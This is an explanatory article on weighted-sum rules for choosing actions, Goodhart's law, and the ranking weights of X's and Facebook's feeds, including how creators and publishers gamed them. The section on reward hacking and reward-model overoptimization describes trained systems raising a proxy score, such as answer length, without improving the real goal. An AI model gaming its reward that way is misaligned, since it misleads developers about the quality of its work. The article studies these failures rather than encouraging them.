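# Weighted proxy objectives for choosing actions, and how they get gamed

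## How a weighted-sum rule chooses an action, and what a proxy is

A weighted proxy objective is a formula for choosing among possible actions. A system gives each action several scores, multiplies each score by its own fixed weight, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. Analysts in operations research have long used this method to compare options such as airport sites and weapons programs. Social media companies now use it to rank posts, some driving systems use it to pick a path, and AI developers use it to grade and train language models. In these systems, most scores are predictions, and most stand in for something nobody can measure directly, such as whether a post was worth a reader's time. The total can therefore go up while the thing the designers wanted gets worse.

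### The rule, worked through

Each option open to the system is a candidate action, or candidate for short. A criterion score, written sᵢ(a), is a number for how well candidate a does on criterion i. Somebody may have measured it, or a model may have predicted it. The weight wᵢ is the number that multiplies that score. The weighted-sum rule is then: choose the candidate a with the largest value of

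Σ wᵢ sᵢ(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + wₙsₙ(a).

Suppose a commuter has three ways to get to work. The criteria are minutes saved compared with the bus, dollars saved compared with a ten-dollar taxi, and a comfort rating from 0 to 10. Their weights are 1, 2 and 3, respectively.

| Candidate | Minutes saved (weight 1) | Dollars saved (weight 2) | Comfort (weight 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 20 | 2 | 4 | 20 + 4 + 12 = 36 |
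| Train | 10 | 5 | 7 | 10 + 10 + 21 = 41 |
| Bus | 0 | 9 | 5 | 0 + 18 + 15 = 33 |

The train wins when time saved is recorded in minutes. If it is recorded in hours and the weights stay the same, the car's 20 becomes 0.33 and the train's 10 becomes 0.17, so the totals are 16.3 for the car, 31.2 for the train and 33 for the bus. The bus now wins, though the journeys haven't changed. Multiplying the weight on time by 60 puts the train back on top. A weight of 1 on time therefore has no meaning without a unit, such as "per minute".

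The ranges of the scores matter as much as their units. Comfort has the largest weight in the table, but it changes the total least because the candidates differ by only 3 comfort points. Going from the worst score to the best adds 9 to the total for comfort, 14 for money and 20 for time.

Normalization usually gives the worst level of each criterion a 0 and the best a 1, and scales the weights to add up to 1. This reverses the order of the commuter's weights, which become about 0.47 for time, 0.33 for money and 0.21 for comfort, but it doesn't change the ranking of the three journeys.

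If normalization defines "worst" and "best" by the candidates present, adding a poor candidate can change which one wins. With equal weights of 1 on the three normalized criteria, the train scores 1.93, the bus 1.33 and the car 1.00. Suppose walking is added as a fourth candidate. It takes 50 minutes longer than the bus, saves the full ten dollars and rates 0 for comfort, which widens the range of all three criteria. Walking finishes last, but the bus now scores 2.30 and the train 2.23, so the commuter's choice switches from the train to the bus. Fixing the worst and best values in advance prevents this.

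### Weights as exchange rates

By choosing weights, a designer sets the exchange rates between objectives. With the original weights, a dollar is worth two minutes, and a point of comfort is worth three minutes or a dollar fifty. Doubling all three weights changes no choice, because only the ratios matter. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls such a ratio a value trade-off, meaning how much gain on one objective makes up for a loss on another. The paper describes twelve mistakes that people often make in setting these trade-offs.

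A likely mistake in setting weights is to ask people how important each criterion is and use their answers. On normalized scores, a criterion with a wider range should get a larger weight, other things being equal, because the step from 0 to 1 represents a larger difference. In two experiments reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), weights from direct questions about importance did not respond to the range at all. Weights from explicit trade-offs and from "swing weighting", in which people judge how much the move from worst to best on each criterion is worth, did respond, but less than the theory requires. The British government's guidance for civil servants, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, describes swing weighting as the critical element of the method. A team that chooses weights by feel,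 without considering ranges, has probably set trade-offs that it would reject if it saw them spelled out.

### When adding makes sense

A weighted sum holds these prices constant, so it values a point of comfort at a dollar fifty on every trip, whatever its length. But what people will pay for comfort often depends on the length of the trip. Many would pay extra for a better seat on a ninety-minute ride, but few would on a ten-minute one.

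With three or more criteria, an additive formula can represent a person's preferences if and only if the criteria are mutually preferentially independent. This means that, for any subset of the criteria, the person ranks combinations within the subset the same way whatever the fixed levels of the other criteria. Smith and Dyer (2021) restate this standard result in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, citing the economist Gérard Debreu and the 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. The commuter's preferences fail this condition if how much they would give up for comfort depends on the length of the ride. No choice of weights or transformation of the individual scores can then represent those preferences as a sum.

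Passing the test does not justify adding up whatever scores are available. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a stretch of life as its quality, times the square root of its length in years, times some function of consumption. These preferences are independent in the required sense because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but the scores being added must then be logarithms. An analyst who asks which quality of life lies halfway between 0.2 and 1 will naturally be told 0.6, and will build a score that rises in a straight line with quality. On the logarithmic score that the sum requires, the halfway point is 0.447.

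The error can reverse a choice. Suppose the analyst rescales quality and the square root of years to run from 0 to 1 (with 50 years as the maximum), weights them equally and holds consumption fixed. Living two years in perfect health then scores 0.60, and living 18 years at quality 0.5 scores 0.49. But the person's own formula gives the 18 years a value of 2.12, which is 50% higher than the 1.41 it gives the two years.

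Practitioners seldom discuss any of this. Smith and Dyer's discussion began with a US Air Force study that added up 134 attributes to compare 43 system concepts. The study described its method only as "standard decision analysis techniques".

### The case for crude sums

Crude weighted sums do surprisingly well. The psychologist Robyn Dawes assembled the evidence in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), which compared expert judgment with weighted sums, some with weights fitted to data and others with weights that nobody had optimized.

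One data set came from Dawes's department at the University of Oregon. Faculty members had rated 111 graduate students some years after admission, and the task was to predict those ratings from a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The admissions committee's judgments correlated 0.19 with the later ratings (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one), though that comparison was possible for only 23 of the students. A regression, which fits the weights to past cases, reached 0.38 on new cases. Putting the three predictors on a common scale and adding them reached 0.48.

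Dawes set this beside four other comparisons. The "random" column gives the average for sums with arbitrary weights of the right sign.

| Prediction task | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
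| Faculty ratings, Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses under an artificial formula | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | none given |

Fitted weights do best only in the first row, where the data are plentiful (861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 cases per weight). The Illinois studies had 90 students and 10 variables. Dawes put the threshold at 15 or 20 cases per variable, below which fitted weights mostly reflect noise. In the last row, the true formula was a sum of products, ij + jk + ik, but plain addition still tracked it almost perfectly because increasing any variable always increased the result. Dawes concluded that people are good at picking the right variables and knowing whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome, but bad at combining them.

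Dawes explains this with what he calls, borrowing a phrase, a "flat maximum": near the best weights, large changes in the weights barely alter the output. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal spread, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. Dawes adds the condition that the variables must not be negatively correlated. If X and Y correlate at r, the two sums correlate at (4 + 5r)/(5 + 4r), which is 0.5 at r = −0.5 and zero at r = −0.8. This matters a lot for choosing actions, because screening removes the plainly inferior candidates, and among those that remain, more of one good thing tends to mean less of another. So the robustness Dawes found is weakest for the choices where people disagree most about the weights.

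Weighted sums also have a political advantage, because people can read them. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, civil liberties groups objected, and both sides brought in ballistics experts to argue for a conclusion. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, had policymakers name the criteria (stopping power, injury, and danger to bystanders) and had the experts score the bullets on each. Since nobody could agree on weights, the researchers made them equal. The winning bullet stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. Dawes concedes in a footnote that all but eight bullets were inferior to some other bullet, so any weighting would have picked one of those eight. Most of the benefit probably came from separating the facts from the values, which a weighted sum requires.

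### What no choice of weights can reach

Suppose three candidates are each scored from 0 to 10 on two criteria. P scores (10, 0), Q scores (0, 10), and R, the balanced one, scores (4, 4). Let the first weight be w and the second 1 − w. Then P totals 10w, Q totals 10(1 − w), and R totals 4 whatever w is. Either w or 1 − w is at least one half, so P or Q always totals at least 5 and R never wins. Yet neither P nor Q beats R on both criteria, and many people would prefer R to either of them.

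The set of all weighted averages of the candidates is their convex hull, and a weighted sum can select only candidates on its outer edge. Here the edge runs straight from P to Q through (5, 5), and R lies behind it. A balanced candidate at (6, 6) would lie beyond this line and win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. Without such a candidate, a designer who sees too much of P and raises the second weight will keep getting P until the choice switches abruptly to Q, with no compromise at any setting.

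Other rules can pick R. A product multiplies the scores, so a zero on any criterion makes the total zero: R gets 16 and the others 0. A minimum uses each candidate's lowest score, which is 4 for R and 0 for the others. A gate is a condition that a candidate must meet before its other scores count, and designers usually build it in by multiplying the rest of the total by 0 or 1. Strict priority compares candidates on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties; it would choose P or Q here. These rules have drawbacks too. Under a minimum, for example, even a large improvement in any score except the lowest leaves the candidate's total unchanged.

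### Proxies, targets and Goodhart's law

In Dawes's studies, nobody was trying to get a high total. The students' records were already fixed when a formula ranked them. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells one of Dawes's examples, in which the frequency of sex minus the frequency of arguments predicts quite well how happy a couple say they are. One woman who kept the count for the researchers decided to file for divorce when she saw it. Measuring had affected the thing measured, even though nobody was trying to improve the number.

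A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of the target, which is what the designers want. In a weighted-sum rule, each criterion score may be a proxy. For example, a comfort rating is a proxy for how a person feels on arrival. The total is a proxy for the overall merit of the choice. A proxy may track its target closely for years and stop doing so once somebody optimizes it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

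Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who worked at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set policy by the money supply. Each tended to pick whichever measure of money had shown the steadiest link to national income. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a recollection reposted online, Goodhart says that by 1975 many of these links had broken, and that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart remarked that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The remark was a joke of sorts, and decades later, in an interview for Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart was still a little rueful about being better known for a throwaway line than for hundreds of serious articles.

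The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997) is about audits of British universities, and the sentence concerned examination results. "Target" there means the proxy, the figure that people must hit, rather than the thing wanted.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

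The regressional variant can arise from random error alone, when the proxy M equals the goal G plus an error. Candidates with a high M tend to have both a high G and a positive error. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal spread, a candidate with M = 4 has an expected G of only 2. Similarly, a basketball team that drafts by height alone gets players who are better than average, but not the best ones. The same effect causes the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest estimate to be an overestimate.

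*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* denies that this variant belongs under Goodhart's law at all. The objection has some merit, because with well-behaved noise, picking the highest M is still the best available choice, and a statistician can calculate the disappointment in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) accordingly treats this variant as the easiest to overcome.

The effect depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same equation mathematically and finds that the effect is weak when the errors are normal. If very large errors are common enough (formally, if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), then among the candidates with the highest M, a higher M goes with a lower G. Choosing the top scorer is then worse than choosing one slightly further down. This limits Dawes's defense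 of correlation as the right measure for predictions, which was that most choices are about ranking. A correlation averages over all the candidates, but a rule that takes the maximum depends on those at the very top.

In the extremal variant, the relationship between proxy and goal holds in the ordinary range but breaks outside it. A taste for sugar guided people toward nourishing food when sugar was scarce, but it misleads them in a supermarket. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads low once the wind exceeds the gauge's limit. This failure is harder to foresee than noise because it doesn't show up in data from the ordinary range.

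In the causal variant, someone changes the proxy without affecting the goal. For example, a teacher who raises the grades in the register raises the measure of learning without improving anyone's learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies models that predict how people would rate an answer, gives a less obvious example. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a model may learn to reward length. A system that optimizes the model's ratings will then produce longer answers that are no better.

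The adversarial variant involves a second party with aims of its own. The stock example is the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras for the reward. In the story, the breeders understood the proxy but had no interest in the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call the story "supposed", but its logic is sound whether or not it happened.

Several of these can operate at once. Manheim and Garrabrant work with a single measure and note that several measures together behave similarly. But a weighted sum also lets an error on one criterion offset real losses on the others, at a rate set by the weights. In the commuting example, suppose the bus company persuades its passengers to rate comfort at 8 when the ride deserves 5. The three undeserved points raise the bus's total from 33 to 42, which puts it ahead of the train, so the rule chooses the slower trip.

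### Reward hacking, policies and probability estimates

Reward hacking means raising the proxy in a way that fails to improve the target or makes it worse. In machine learning, the "reward" is the number that training pushes a system to increase. Reward hacking refers to what the optimizing system does, whereas Goodhart's law describes a statistical relationship. It may happen without any intention to cheat, simply because the search found a high number. Researchers have also defined reward hacking formally and proved theorems about which rewards allow it.

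A weighted sum can affect a system's choices in two ways. The system may compute the sum for every candidate action when it chooses, as the commuter did. Or developers may use the sum as the reward during training to shape a policy, which is the rule, often a neural network, that a system uses to map situations to actions. The trained policy may never compute the sum again, but the sum's flaws are then in the policy's behavior, where nobody can inspect them term by term.

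Many criterion scores are probabilities, such as the chance that a reader will reply to a post or that a plan will succeed. They can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. Discrimination is the ability to rank successes above failures, even if the probabilities themselves are inaccurate. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces 30 percent every day is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A forecaster who gives 52 percent on every wet day and 51 percent on every dry day discriminates perfectly but is very poorly calibrated.

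If a rule has only one criterion, its model only needs good discrimination, meaning that it ranks the candidates in the right order. In a weighted sum, the sizes of the probabilities matter too. If a model's probabilities are all twice as high as they should be, the effect on the choice is the same as doubling that criterion's weight, and the designers would not notice the error by looking at the weights they wrote down.

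## The X feed: predicted reactions added into one score

X, formerly Twitter, uses a weighted sum to rank posts in its main feed, For You. The feed mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from accounts they don't. For each candidate post, a model predicts how likely the viewer is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products. The company published the weights in August 2026.

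### How a post gets its score

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, describes what happens when someone opens the app. X first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the viewer follows, and a model called Phoenix searches for promising posts from other accounts. X then filters out duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts containing words the viewer has muted, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

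Phoenix then predicts the viewer's reactions to each remaining post from a record of the viewer's past actions. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and X (2026) adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by xAI. It makes about sixty predictions per post. Most are probabilities, but one is the number of seconds the viewer will spend looking at the post.

Phoenix scores each candidate separately, so a poor post in the batch can't change the order of the others, as adding the walk did for the commuter. (The code also contains a mode that scores posts against the batch average. It is off.)

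The main weights in August were these, according to the list that Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, took from the code:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copies the link to share it | 20 |
| Replies | 5 |
| Quotes the post | 5 |
| Sends it by direct message | 5 |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Reposts it | 1 |
| Likes it | 0.5 |
| Clicks on it | 0.4 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
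| Visits the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Taps "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

X's engineers explain in a comment beside these numbers that each weight reflects both how much X values the reaction and how often it happens. People copy links far less often than they like posts, so the predicted probability of a copy is nearly always tiny and needs a large weight to affect the total noticeably. As with the commuter's comfort rating, a large weight therefore doesn't imply a large influence. Because each weight combines value and rarity, nobody can tell from the 20 alone whether X values copied links highly or just sees few of them.

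### Two posts compared

Suppose a viewer could see either of two posts. Post A explains a new train timetable, and post B mocks people who take the train. The probabilities below are invented, the weights are from August, and the table leaves out the other reactions.

| Reaction (weight) | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like (0.5) | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
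| Reply (5) | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.250 |
| Repost (1) | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Copied link (20) | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Not interested (−43.2) | 0.001 | −0.043 | 0.002 | −0.086 |
| Report (−234) | 0.00005 | −0.012 | 0.0002 | −0.047 |
| **Total** | | **0.155** | | **0.177** |

B scores higher only because of its predicted replies. The viewer is less likely to like, repost or share B, and more likely to reject or report it.

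B's lead depends on a very accurate prediction of reports, though. If the true chance of a report on B is 3 in 10,000 rather than 2, B's total drops to 0.153 and A ranks first. More generally, an error of 0.0005 in the predicted probability of a report changes a post's total by 0.117 points, which is more than the 0.10 that a 0.2 probability of a like adds.

Errors of that size are hard to detect. Ten thousand showings of posts like B would bring an average of two reports at one probability and three at the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. X has enough data to check its report predictions across the whole feed, but it must have much less for any one kind of post and viewer.

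### Adjustments after the sum

X then makes five adjustments in order. The first moves negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, which ranks those posts below all others but keeps them in the same order relative to each other. The second can lift one post to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people have seen the post.

The third adjustment keeps one author from filling the feed. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third 43.75%. The score of a post that follows k others by the same author is multiplied by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, so the multiplier never falls below a quarter.

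The fourth multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if it comes from an account the viewer doesn't follow, or if it is a reply or repost from an account the viewer does follow. If A comes from an account the viewer follows and B doesn't, B's score falls to 0.133, below A's.

The last adjustment favors variety by penalizing posts that resemble others in the selection. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how much weight the score gets relative to variety, and X sets it to 0.65.

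Fifty posts remain after these steps, but only 35 reach the screen. The extras are needed because a separate set of visibility rules can still remove posts for spam, abuse and other violations, however many replies they are predicted to get. The rules are stricter for authors the user doesn't follow, whose posts face 26 additional checks.

### Why one report does not cancel 468 likes

Soon after the release, people claimed that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Malk warned in a thread posted on the day of the release, *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, that "One report can destroy your entire post."

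But the formula uses predicted probabilities, not counts of likes or reports. Antipov reports that X's developers added a note to the code on August 14 to make this clear. The −234 multiplies the probability that this viewer will report the post, which X puts, on average, at less than a thousandth of the probability of a like. At exactly a thousandth, the report term would subtract 0.234 points for every 0.5 that the like term adds, so on average predicted reports subtract less than half of what predicted likes add.

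The score weighs the predicted probability of a report 468 times as heavily as the predicted probability of a like. For a given viewer, a rise of 0.0005 in the chance of a report therefore offsets a rise of 0.234 in the chance of a like.

An actual report has an indirect effect. According to X, it mainly changes what the system recommends to people who behave like the person who reported, and it counts for ranking only if that person saw the post in the home feed. So a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should gain little. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that coordinated reports could still influence training, moderation or other systems outside the formula.

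### How the weights have changed

Musk first released parts of the feed's code on March 31, 2023 (Robison, 2023). CSMaP, a research center at New York University, found that key parameters were missing from the code, but Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the weights in an explanatory file. PostEverywhere, which sells a tool for scheduling posts, lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with, −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

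According to CSMaP, a reply is worth 27 reposts, twice PostEverywhere's figure. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noted that the company had already updated the file once since the release, which may explain the difference.

X published a new version of the code in January 2026, without the weights. The company announced that it had removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning the signals about posts and users that engineers used to define themselves, but it kept the hand-set formula. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, which had assumed the formula was gone too, found it in the May release, with 22 weighted actions. X's staff still set the weight of each reaction, while Phoenix learns from data to predict what people will do.

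X has kept changing the weights since August. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 at the start of December. Only the ratios between weights matter, and the weight on a like had also risen by December, from 0.5 to 0.708. The "not interested" penalty was 86 times the weight on a like in August and is 79 times that weight now, so it has shrunk relative to likes, though it has grown relative to replies.

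After the same change, a copied link counts as much as 28 likes, down from 40, and the famous figure of 468 falls to about 331. With the new weights on likes and "not interested", and everything else as before, the timetable post scores 0.184 and the sneer 0.164. Their order has reversed, although the posts and the viewer are the same.

### Posts written for the formula

Advice to creators followed within days of the August release. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) repeated Business Insider's list of how much each reaction counts, and *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) explained "reply loops" to musicians. Foreground Digital, an agency, told its readers to write posts that people forward, reasoning that an author can beg for a like but not for a copied link. X's code now names a check for "copy link bait", so authors evidently can beg for copied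 links too.

Some of this advice is harmless or even good. A post that makes sense without a click is a better post, whatever the author's motive. Other advice is meant only to raise the score. Earlier in the year, VentureBeat (2026) had urged companies to get employees and partners to react to an announcement within ten minutes to "artificially spike" a signal of early interest, which would not make the announcement itself more interesting.

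A post written to attract replies, for example by ending with "agree or disagree?", may get more of them, in which case Phoenix's high predicted probability of a reply is correct. But a reply then no longer indicates that the post was worth reading. This is the causal variant of Goodhart's law, and a more accurate model would not fix it.

It also happens without any scheming, because people reply to things that make them angry. 404 Media (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, a product executive at X, has called the reply predictor the largest contributor to ragebait on the site. The article covers a study of the feed in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which found that ranking by engagement pulls the feed away from the values that users say they hold. The study also found more ragebait in the feeds of people who identify as Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear. Stanford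 HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, says in its summary of the study that the feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behavior. We would expect this if the problem comes mainly from the choice of proxy and less from prediction error.

X has tried several remedies, including giving more weight to replies that are likely to be friendly. In July 2026 Bier announced a boost for posts between people who follow each other, and complained that the reply section had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize" (Engadget, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, 2026). In the August code, an original post has a reply weight of 20 if its author and the viewer follow each other, instead of the usual 5. For the timetable post, this would nearly double the August total,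 from 0.155 to 0.305. The boost adds almost nothing to a friend's post that the viewer is unlikely to answer.

Another remedy is to rely more on reading time. Musk said in October that X was developing models to better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish it, though IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) called the effect on feeds uncertain. Reading time is harder to solicit than replies, but it is still a proxy, since people can spend as long on a confusing post as on a good one.

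### The reply-bait labels

The most direct remedy is a set of labels that a spam check running on Grok assigns to posts that push people to reply, share or click. X added the labels to its public code on November 19 but didn't turn them on at first. Since the release at the start of December, the system has looked up the labels of the top 200 candidates each time it builds a feed.

X says its ranking does not count predicted replies for a post with the reply label. The share and click labels do the same for predicted shares and clicks. The reply label is in effect a gate on one criterion, since it multiplies the reply term by zero and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged. With that label, the post sneering at train passengers would drop 0.25 points from its August score of 0.177 to −0.073, which would put it at the bottom of the feed.

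It is uncertain whether any post has lost points this way yet, because the public code is missing the last switch, which is inside the ranking step. The lookup suggests, but does not prove, that the penalty is active, since fetching 200 labels per feed would otherwise be unnecessary. Other measures are in the code but turned off, including a 70% cut for strangers' posts that get unusually many reposts per like.

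Because of the labels, an author who wants replies now has to get them without triggering the classifier. People were already giving advice on this in May, before X had published either the weights or these labels. A TAO Daily guide for people promoting cryptocurrency projects told them not to end posts with "what do you think?" because a new classifier flags such endings. A writer can follow that advice and still provoke the same replies in another way, and the advice also discourages honest questions. X has also had to protect ordinary conversation from its separate labels for reply spam. Since December, those labels have skipped an author's answers to people who replied to the author.

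### Should a platform publish its weights?

The main argument for publishing the system is that people can scrutinize it. Anyone can now see that X treats a predicted reply as worth several times a predicted like, and can object. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, also told TechCrunch that outsiders could run parts of the system themselves and submit improvements, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Publication can help users too. When the 2023 weights came out, the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the large weight on negative feedback because it meant that people could improve their own feeds by using the "not interested" button.

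The institute also named the main risk, that people will use the information to game the system. The large amount of advice in August shows that many wanted to, but not that secrecy would have stopped them. In January, when the new weights were still hidden, creators gave each other tips anyway, and PiunikaWeb (2026) published some based on the 2023 weights. Dataconomy reported that John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said of such interpretations, "They can't possibly draw those conclusions from what was released". Hiding the weights made the advice less accurate but no less popular. Anyone who posts often can also learn, without seeing the formula, that replies and shares help.

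Thickstun's larger complaint, in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), was that the January code was "redacted" and gave a "pretense" of transparency, since nobody could use it for a real audit. The August release partly addresses this by including the weights and the code that trains Phoenix. But it omits the live model's trained parameters, so an outsider can see the weight on a reply but can't reproduce the probability that X multiplies by it. It also leaves several cutoffs in the safety rules blank.

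Outsiders also cannot confirm that the site runs the code X has published, a doubt several Slashdot readers raised. Musk promised in July to invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Without such a check, the published weights are somewhat better evidence of what X says it values than of what its users see.

The case for publishing the weights is stronger than the case for publishing the bait detectors. Someone trying to game the feed learns little from seeing a weight of 5 on replies that they couldn't learn from experience, and critics can see exactly what trade-off X has made. But an author who had the instructions Grok follows to label bait could test each draft until it passed. X has kept those instructions private, so an author who loses all credit for replies can't check whether the label was fair.

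## Facebook's 2018 change of weights, and how weights could be chosen

Facebook also ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, but it kept its weights secret. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. The documents span several years, so they include evidence of how people changed what they posted after Facebook changed its weights. X's releases are too recent to include such evidence.

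### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favor posts that got people talking to each other. The announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), said the company would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and show those higher in the feed, and would give posts from friends and family priority over public content. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented this as a sacrifice, saying that people would spend less time on Facebook but that the time would be more valuable to them.

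Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on the documents, found a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. The company's new measure, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, awarded points as follows:

| Interaction | Points |
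|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before that adjustment, ten substantial comments were worth as many points as 300 likes, even if all ten commenters were furious.

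The change worked by the company's own measures. In August 2018 tests, time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Yet in a Facebook survey that summer, many users felt their feeds had got worse.

Data scientists later traced part of the trouble to a component called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. The likely reactions of strangers could therefore put a post in a user's feed. In early tests, reducing this component for civic and health topics reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. But the company was by then judging proposals to correct the proxy by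 their effect on the proxy itself. Zuckerberg was open to testing a broader version of the change but, according to a colleague's memo, said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

### The angry reaction

Emoji reactions had a high weight before MSI. Facebook had added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" to the like button in 2016, and in 2017 it made each of them worth five likes, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) in the Washington Post. Facebook reasoned, correctly, that choosing an emoji indicates a stronger impression because it takes an extra step, but that impression may be negative. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click "angry" on things they disliked, although the system would then show them more of the same.

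One employee warned early on that the weight might favor spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on posts containing misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news.

The problem would not have been visible in the totals. In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points for each angry or love click and one for each like, that would be about 2 billion points a week for angry, 55 billion for love and 63 billion for like. But the angry clicks were concentrated on particular kinds of posts, and they could have made up a large part of the score for some of those posts.

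Facebook cut the weight in stages:

| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Staff had proposed separate weights for different emotions in 2019, but the company decided against them. It changed its mind after further research, including the finding that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, the data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook adjusted other weights around the same time, so this change may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the company had worried for three years about a trade-off that didn't appear when it made the change.

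Merrill and Oremus describe two other flaws in the formula. A comment of just "yes" or a full stop had been worth 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed. Scores also had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred points, but a few posts reached a billion. Facebook could penalize a bad post by halving its score, but a post with a billion points would still have half a billion and stay at the top of the feed. A gate that multiplied its score by zero would have removed it from the top.

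### How publishers and parties responded

In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that the staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

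Political parties described the same pressure to Facebook's researchers, who summarized their complaints in April 2019. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, but in the end "you use what works."

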